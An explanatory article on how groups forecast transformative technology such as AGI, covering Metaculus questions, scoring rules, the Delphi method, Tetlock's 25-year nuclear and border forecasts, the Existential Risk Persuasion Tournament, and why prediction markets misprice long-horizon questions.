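# How groups that forecast transformative technology keep long-range work going

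## Who forecasts transformative technology, and why long horizons are hard to keep

Technology forecasting tries to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Some forecasts concern *transformative technology*, which could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and most of these are now about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The predicted dates are often decades away. Forecasters commonly call a forecast long-range if it looks at least ten years ahead, although the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no agreed definition.

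### One question, followed through

In June 2019, Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities about future events and are scored for accuracy, opened the question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* Full emulation means that a computer runs a complete working copy of a human brain. By late 2025, 173 people had answered, and their combined estimate was November 2073. The question closes to forecasts at the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2300.

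The time between making a forecast and learning the answer is the *forecast horizon*. If the estimate is right, a forecast made on the opening day has a horizon of 54 years. A forecaster who was 25 on that day would be about 79 when the answer came, and 106 when the question closed.

Any registered user can write a question like this one, and volunteer moderators review each submission. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* list forecasts of ten years or more among the site's main subjects. Much of the advice concerns *resolution*, which means settling a question by comparing what happened with criteria that the author wrote in advance. For brain emulation, the criteria have to define "successfully" and "in full" for readers who may not be born yet. The guidelines recommend a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who looked at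 the question could say definitely whether the criteria had come true. A question about whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not give it fails this test, because nobody has defined how to tell one kind of goal from another. Metaculus also turns away questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless they seem important enough, and a disputed claim to have emulated a brain could easily take longer.

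The forecasters are volunteers who mostly earn points. The site combines their forecasts into a median that gives recent entries more weight, so the estimate stays current only if people keep forecasting. About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, eleven times as many as have answered the question on brains. A question on the first 100-megawatt fusion power plant had 246 forecasters in late 2024, when Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was offering $2,500 in prizes for predictions about the following year.

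The only funding for the brain question comes through Metaculus, the company that runs the site. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to stated public aims. It hosts tournaments for other organisations and hires out professional forecasters. In 2022 it secured $5.5 million in core funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its dedicated forecasting fund has been inactive since March 2026.

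Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a public question, and the site's rules cover some of the problems that can arise during a long wait. If a data source disappears, Metaculus tries to find an equivalent. For its most important questions, it may name a "resolution council", a person or group authorized to resolve the question, and it can replace members who are no longer available. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if the facts are clear but the wording no longer fits them. Nobody gets a score in either case. All of these provisions depend on Metaculus, an eleven-year-old company, surviving until the scheduled resolution in 273 years.

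### Scores, markets and the meaning of AGI

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The best known for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. Take the probability *p*, write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the gap:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome.

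The rule is also *proper*, which means an honest forecast has the best expected score. Suppose someone believes an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. But *o* has no value until somebody resolves the question, so nobody can yet use the score to tell a careful forecaster of brain emulation from a careless one.

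A *superforecaster* is a person with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. A *forecasting platform*, such as Metaculus, collects probabilities directly from forecasters and scores them. In a *prediction market*, people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, and the prices serve as probability estimates. If a share that would pay one dollar sells for 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 30% chance.

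*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses roughly this definition and lists seven others. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

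Platforms need something more checkable than either. Matthew Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question on general AI sets four requirements for a single system, and Manifold's market of the same name reproduces them. The system must pass a two-hour test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions, and it must reach set scores on two collections of test problems, one covering many fields of knowledge and one covering programming. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers would settle the question. Failing those, a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. As of October 2025, the question was due to close in December 2199, long after all three committee members would have died.

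Forecasts for AGI have changed a great deal. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020. The estimate on Barnett's question was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 that autumn, and April 2030 again in December 2026. Forecasters who once expected to wait half a century for an answer now expect one in under four years. The expected wait on the brain question has not shortened in this way.

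### The groups that do the work

Expert panels question people who work on the technology. Grace and colleagues survey large numbers of AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. Panellists know the technical obstacles at first hand, but none has a track record on AGI itself because no AGI forecast has yet reached its date.

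Crowd platforms take forecasts from anyone who signs up and rely on many participants and scorekeeping. By late 2025, Metaculus had collected about 3 million predictions on some 21,000 questions, of which roughly 9,200 had resolved. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar site, where members can also post their reasoning and challenge one another's assumptions.

On prediction markets, forecasters bet on their predictions, using real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that prediction markets, until then a niche pastime, became a business worth billions of dollars in 2026. Traders' money stays tied up until a question resolves, which is a much more serious problem for questions about AGI than for questions about next month's election.

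Some research organisations build models of the technology. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the brain's computing capacity to project when AI developers would have comparable resources. Her median was around 2050. Readers can inspect and change each assumption in such a model, but somebody has to keep the inputs current. Progress soon made Cotra's inputs outdated, and Sarma and colleagues report that analysts who put newer trend data into models of this kind get central dates around 2030.

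Scenario writers describe in detail one way events could unfold, as the AI Futures Project did in *AI 2027* (2025). Their readers are often planners who want to rehearse a response. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use numerical forecasts to prepare in a similar way, and point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Foresight offices, such as Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, are standing government units that study developments many years ahead. Their staff are on the public payroll, which few of the other groups can offer, but only for as long as the government in power wants to keep them.

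### From RAND to the tournaments

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. RAND began a few years later, partly to do this kind of work for the Air Force. Its researchers soon found that in expert committees, a forceful member can sway the others, discussion wanders off topic, and people who talk openly tend to conform. RAND developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s and 1960s to address these problems.

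A Delphi study runs in rounds. The organisers send every expert the same questionnaire and ask for reasons as well as answers. They then circulate a summary without names, combine the answers into a median, and invite everyone to revise their answers. The rounds continue until the group agrees, the answers stop changing, or a preset number of rounds has passed. Because the answers are anonymous, rank and eloquence count for less. Critics say the procedure pushes people towards consensus and can hide valuable minority views.

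In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND published a long-range Delphi study in which they asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who left to co-found the Hudson Institute in 1961, took a freer approach, writing scenarios with his circle. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener presented these alongside long lists of expected inventions.

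Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for a track record of the forecasts from those decades in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (2019) and found little he could use. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, one from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they would be. Forecasters also rarely attached probabilities. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders went back to check even the most prominent studies.

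The National Research Council would judge a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions rather than by its accuracy, which is a fair view of what forecasts are for. But the council also concedes that only hindsight can show whether a decision was good, so either test requires someone to check the results years later.

Tetlock designed his project to score political experts' forecasts, which had horizons of up to 25 years. But when he published his book on the project in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Further results on the long horizons did not appear until 2023.

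Research then turned to short-range questions. From 2011 to 2015 the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded tournaments in which teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and its best performers were the first superforecasters. Muehlhauser points out that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Because the questions resolved quickly, the researchers learned within a few years which people and methods did well, but those results are only weak evidence about forecasts for a date like 2073.

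Metaculus began in November 2015. Its founders, according to the EA Forum, were Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright, two physical scientists and a data scientist, and they opened the site to questions on any timescale. FRI, which Tetlock co-founded, later ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The organisers asked both groups how likely AI was to cause severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, a question on which no participant will ever receive a score. The worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%.

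By late 2026, AI had largely taken over short-term forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to other kinds.

### What wears long-range work down

Every kind of group in this history faces several of the same pressures. Feedback comes so late that a forecaster who is wrong about brain emulation may never find out, and so cannot learn from the mistake. A score due in fifty years does nothing for anyone's income or standing now. Grants are short, and a discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the notice in which a small forecasting research group wound down, describes raising money year by year from a shrinking set of interested funders. Work inside government depends on officials who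 may dislike a forecast or want the budget for something more urgent. Tests used to measure progress also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues find that AI systems often max out leading benchmarks, the standard tests of their ability, within two years of release, while a question that relies on such tests may stay open for more than a century. The news also draws attention to questions that will be settled soon, as in Metaculus' fall 2026 cup, which offers $5,000 in prizes for forecasts on a new batch of topical questions every week.

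## What the record says about long-range accuracy

Resisting these pressures makes sense only if people can forecast decades ahead better than by guessing, or could learn to. The evidence is thin: a few attempts to grade old predictions, one small study of experts' probability forecasts for events up to 25 years away, and a 2022 tournament whose long-range questions are still open.

### Grading old predictions

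Muehlhauser examined old forecasts in his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy because a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years.

Some forecasts were so vague that it is unclear when they came true. One from 1964 predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so when this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users, millions or billions. Other forecasts were precise, but the facts needed to check them were hard to find. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one only covered people aged 15 and over.

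Even a clean count of hits and misses is of little use without the probabilities the forecasters assigned. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they put 50% on each and badly if they put 90%. When the old forecasters indicated their confidence at all, they typically used words such as "possibly" or "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities.

Another problem is that some forecasts are much easier than others. Anyone can build an accurate record from predictions as easy as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To detect skill, a grader needs a baseline, which is the score a simple method would have earned on the same questions. That method could be polling educated people at the time or extending the past trend in a straight line. Muehlhauser rarely found a baseline. He also found few signs that forecasters had much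 incentive to try hard, since the organisers seldom planned to check the answers. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

The old forecasters may have been good at long-range forecasting, but they didn't leave the kind of record that would prove it.

The best-known case is Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, which Muehlhauser (2017) examined. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% received an average rating of at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives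 for mining were near the bottom.

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which could mean that they expected that share to come true or only that they gave that share a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because of a second list in the book, where they gave 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Everything on the main list should therefore have been above 83%. If each of the 100 forecasts is treated as a 90% forecast, the average Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every item.

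That figure depends on many assumptions. Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so there is no way to tell how surprising the correct forecasts were, and the judges disagreed about loosely worded items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". But Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even on the milder reading of what they meant.

Military technology forecasters seem to have done better. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts use public information to grade predictions for 2020 that writers on future warfare had published in the 1990s. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, which fits the pattern of hits and misses in *The Year 2000*. However, the writers chose what to predict, so they may have scored well partly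 because they picked easy questions. In the Open Philanthropy review, Muehlhauser lists this study among several that were hard to learn from because of their limitations.

Predictions of human-level AI are harder still to grade, because most concern an event that had not happened when they were assessed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 of them with one another in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Experts disagreed widely, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Predictions that had already failed were much like those that could still come true. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, but Katja Grace later traced this result to an error in how they had read their own spreadsheet, and Sotala accepted the correction.

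People who gave the standard forecast in 2012, that AGI was 15 to 25 years away, were predicting a date between 2027 and 2037. The current Metaculus estimate falls inside that range. If AGI does arrive around 2030, they will have been right, but it will be hard to credit them with much skill, because the same forecast made in 1970 was wrong by decades.

### A test that ran for 25 years

The best evidence comes from the 10- and 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected alongside his main project in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

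Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a verified test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have their borders changed by force or negotiation. Everyone gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

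Four of the 1988 forecasters counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or strategy. In 1997 the organisers asked people to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. Eleven qualified on proliferation and nine on borders. On each topic, the rest counted as well-educated generalists.

Tetlock and colleagues compare both groups with two mechanical forecasts. One always predicts no change. The other, the "base rate" forecast, gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share of candidates for which the event eventually happened. Nobody could have known those shares in advance, so this forecast is hard to beat. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

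| Forecast | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear proliferation, the specialists' 25-year forecasts scored better than the generalists' 10-year ones. The specialists gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The generalists' averages were 52% and 13%. The specialists were also wrong less often when they put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50% (23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists).

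Specialists in border disputes did only about as well as generalists. The specialists' average 25-year probability was 37% for changes that happened and 14% for those that didn't. Accuracy also fell faster on borders than on proliferation, with the Brier score worsening by an estimated 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. At 25 years both groups still beat the two mechanical forecasts on borders, but they were only slightly ahead of the base rate.

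Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation is easier to forecast than border changes because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political scientists have no equally solid explanation of why borders move. The specialists' reasoning could be simple. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces held most of them back. This specialist worried about three exceptions, judging that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

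The study's reliance on those three countries is also its main weakness. Across both years and all three horizons, the proliferation scores cover 126 combinations of candidate and period, and the event happened in only ten of them. Pakistan's tests account for five of those ten, so a group that was right about Pakistan for a bad reason would still have looked skilled on half of them. The specialists still lead when the researchers count only the three actual proliferators, or add Iran and other countries that intelligence agencies were watching, so their lead doesn't come from easy forecasts about Sweden or Brazil. But with so few events, a little luck could still have changed the scores substantially.

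The researchers tested the effect of luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon between 2008 and 2022, the proliferation specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. A nuclear war before 2007 would have put them behind. In 1997 they had given a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters had given 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better on that question.

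The Brier score also adds only a small extra penalty for dismissing a disaster that then happens. A forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81, and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98. Under a logarithmic rule, where the penalty is −ln(*p*) if the event happens, the same two forecasters score 2.3 and 4.6. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule for catastrophes, because missing one is a much worse mistake than a few false alarms.

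Another difficulty is getting the arithmetic of long periods right. If an event has the same chance *f* in every period and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over twenty-five. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than a constant risk would require. The proliferation specialists came closest, which may partly explain their accuracy, although real risks don't have to stay constant.

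The forecasters worked under poor conditions. They spent roughly a minute on each country, and the answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to round it down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The researchers readily acknowledge that they chose questions that people had a fair chance of forecasting well, about things that change slowly and where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Sceptics can reasonably reply that a few well-chosen questions from a fairly calm period show little about forecasting in general.

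The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years out. Its relevance to transformative technology is more doubtful. By 1988 the atomic bomb had existed for over forty years, and forecasters only had to say which of several well-known candidate countries would get one. AGI has no earlier cases to count, and people want to know when it will first appear. A closer test would have been to ask physicists in 1920 when the first atomic bomb would explode.

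### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 169 participants about both technology and human survival. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with FRI, reports that 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there must have been at least that many.

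Participants first made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, argued, and wrote a shared page giving the best case for the team's median and for higher and lower estimates. FRI paid bonuses for accuracy, for persuasive reasoning, and for predicting what other participants would say. The tournament had 172 questions, with dates from the next couple of years to the end of the century.

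The most quoted results are forecasts to 2100 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

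Four months of discussion barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be strange if people were carefully weighing evidence, but less strange if they were looking for confirmation of what they already think, and doing so more freely when an embarrassing result is far away. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If they are right, a distant deadline makes people less careful when they forecast, in addition to delaying feedback.

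Some participants offer a more ordinary explanation in their comments on the announcement. One recalls spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waiting so long for replies, often more than a week, that they had to reconstruct the reasoning from notes. Their team had about a dozen members, mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Long-range questions take a lot of work, and even with prize money, many people did not keep it up for four months.

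The experts who signed up were also an unusual group. FRI recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks especially seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. So the gap between 6% and 1% partly reflects the two groups' different social circles, and other experts might have given different answers.

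By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

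Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
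| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four mistakes could have come from one misjudgement about how fast language models would improve. But forecasters had made the same misjudgement before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test results between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and the Metaculus crowd did best. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still forecasting too little progress. In this case, feedback after a year helped people who knew the subject more than people with a general talent for forecasting.

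The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so a simple rule that technology arrives sooner than forecasters think would not have fixed their errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on both questions, though they had been more accurate about AI.

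Individual participants also failed to beat two crude formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

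This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to pay forecasters, but it may reflect the short horizon more than the forecasters' skill. Tetlock's proliferation specialists also did no better than a forecast of "no change" at five years. They did better at ten years, after a few things had changed. Combining forecasts also helped most at 25 years in that study. Human judgement may be worth paying for mainly over periods long enough for the trend to break, but almost nobody has data for those periods.

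### From short-run skill to long-run judgement

FRI had hoped that the short-run questions would show whom to believe about the long-run ones. If accurate forecasters had clustered around one view of extinction risk, that would have been a reason to favour it. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a track record on the 38 short-run questions doesn't help in choosing between estimates of 6% and 1%.

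FRI could compare people's short-run accuracy only with their long-run opinions, because their long-run accuracy is still unknown. Good short-run forecasters could prove more accurate on the long-run questions too, even though they currently disagree with one another about the largest risks. The participants were also fairly similar in skill, and 38 questions are not many for measuring the differences between them.

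In FRI's follow-up with worried and sceptical forecasters, short-range questions had a better chance of settling the argument. FRI's research director estimates that the 22 participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

Neither group changed its view much. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Participants then said how they would change their estimates depending on whether various events happened by 2030. Even the most informative question was expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups already agreed on some major points, such as a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and they disagreed mostly about what would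 follow and how soon.

Tetlock's study is the only one here that follows the same people from short horizons to long ones. The proliferation specialists were ahead at both 5 and 25 years, while the border specialists were never ahead. It seems fair to infer that a lead in one subject can last for decades if the same causes stay at work. The results don't justify assuming that people who forecast one subject well, such as elections, will forecast another well, such as AI. According to Tetlock and colleagues, training raises accuracy by around 8 to 12% and picking superforecasters raises it by 25 to 40%, but researchers measured both effects on short-range questions.

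Knowing which forecasters have the better record sometimes makes almost no difference to the forecast. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years. The proliferation specialists, who had the better record at 10 and 25 years, gave averages of 29% and 40%, while the others gave 30% and 42%.

Estimates of very small probabilities are also doubtful because they can depend heavily on how a question is worded. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to such numbers. But the employee had no measurement of how much smaller, and a fraction of the effect seen in the public would exceed the difference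 between 6% and 1%.

The next large batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. FRI plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Only the 2050 questions come due more than ten years after the forecasts, and a participant who was 40 during the tournament will be 68 by then.

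## Why markets and leaderboards favour questions that resolve soon

For a tournament participant, the main difficulty with a question that resolves in 2050 is the long wait for a score. A trader also gives up the return that the staked money could have earned elsewhere, so a correct bet can still earn less than another investment would have.

### What waiting costs a trader

Suppose a market asks whether a technology will exist by a date *T* years away. On that date, a YES share pays $1 if the technology exists, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader thinks the probability that it will exist is *p*, could earn an annual return of *r* elsewhere, and plans to hold any shares until that date.

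If a YES share costs *q*, its expected payout is *p*, while the same money invested elsewhere would grow to *q*(1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Buying YES makes sense only if

*q* < *p* / (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

A NO share costs 1 − *q* and has an expected payout of 1 − *p*. The same comparison shows that buying NO makes sense only if

*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and must wait ten years for the question to resolve. Money invested at 5% would grow by a factor of 1.63 in that time, so the trader buys YES only below about 6 cents, and buys NO only when YES costs more than about 45 cents. Between those prices the trader does nothing, so if everyone in the market has the same belief and alternatives, any price in that range can persist.

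Suppose a market puts the chance of an event within ten years at 30%, and a trader thinks it is 10%. A NO share costs 70 cents, and the trader expects 90 cents back after ten years, a return of about 2.5% a year. Invested at 5%, the same 70 cents would grow to $1.14, so the trader has no financial reason to correct a price they think is three times too high.

The market price of an unlikely event can err further above a trader's own estimate than below it, because betting against the event ties up nearly a dollar a share, while betting on it ties up only a few cents. Prices can therefore easily be too high for unlikely events in the distant future and too low for very likely ones. Anyone who reads a market's 30% for a distant breakthrough as a 30% chance could be badly misled.

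The calculation leaves out some practical factors. A trader who expects others to come round soon can sell early at a profit, which adds to the incentive to correct the price. Fees and the risk that the platform will close before it pays reduce that incentive. The range shows only how wrong a price can get before anyone has a reason to fix it, and actual prices may be much closer to the truth.

### How far real prices drift

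In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO shares cost about 96 cents. That price implied a 4% chance of his return if read as a probability. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that someone who bought NO at 96 cents would earn about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year. Traders could have been practically certain of the outcome and still refused to pay more.

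To measure the effect, Gebele and Matthes collected Polymarket questions on which one side's price stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, with no large reversal later. They used the highest of these prices to estimate the return traders demanded for waiting, which averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on the method. Some of that return may compensate traders for doubt about the outcome or about Polymarket itself, so the estimates are probably somewhat high.

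The longer Polymarket traders had to wait for settlement, the more they underpriced near-certain outcomes. Correcting prices for the estimated return removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern but barely improved accuracy overall. Prices quoted more than 180 days before settlement had an average Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.032 in the last 30 days, and the correction improved the score for those early prices by only 0.6%. Most of the extra error at longer horizons seems to arise because distant events are harder to predict. The data don't show what happens over ten years, since few Polymarket questions last even a year.

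An older analysis by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade found larger distortions. When markets had more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026).

### Paying traders to wait

One remedy is for the platform to pay interest on the money traders have staked. If it credits *i* a year whether the bet wins or loses, each dollar staked earns an extra (1 + *i*)<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 by the end. In both conditions above, (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> is then replaced by

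1 + (1 + *r*)<sup>*T*</sup> − (1 + *i*)<sup>*T*</sup>

At 4% interest, this comes to 1.15 instead of 1.63 in the ten-year example, and the range of prices that can go uncorrected narrows to about 9% to 22%. If the platform pays as much interest as the trader could earn elsewhere, the range disappears. The table gives the range for a trader who believes the probability is 10% and could earn 5% elsewhere.

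| Years to resolution | No interest | 4% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% to 14.3% | 9.9% to 10.9% |
| 5 | 7.8% to 29.5% | 9.4% to 15.1% |
| 10 | 6.1% to 44.7% | 8.7% to 21.6% |
| 25 | 3.0% to 73.4% | 5.8% to 47.7% |

Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024. Its announcement, *Great deal. Bad graphic design*, gave a rate of 4.05% on both cash and open positions, varying with the Federal Reserve's rates. By December 2026 Kalshi was paying 3.50% to eligible users in the United States who kept an average of at least $250 in their accounts. At that rate, the ten-year range in the example is about 8% to 26%. Kalshi offers 7% only on some positions in perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on the prices of assets such as bitcoin and gold.

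Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a 4% "holding reward" on selected markets, paid from its own treasury. Polymarket says the reward is meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but the 13 eligible events it lists are all about elections, political leaders leaving office, or a ceasefire in Ukraine. None is about technology, and none is due to resolve later than the 2028 US presidential election.

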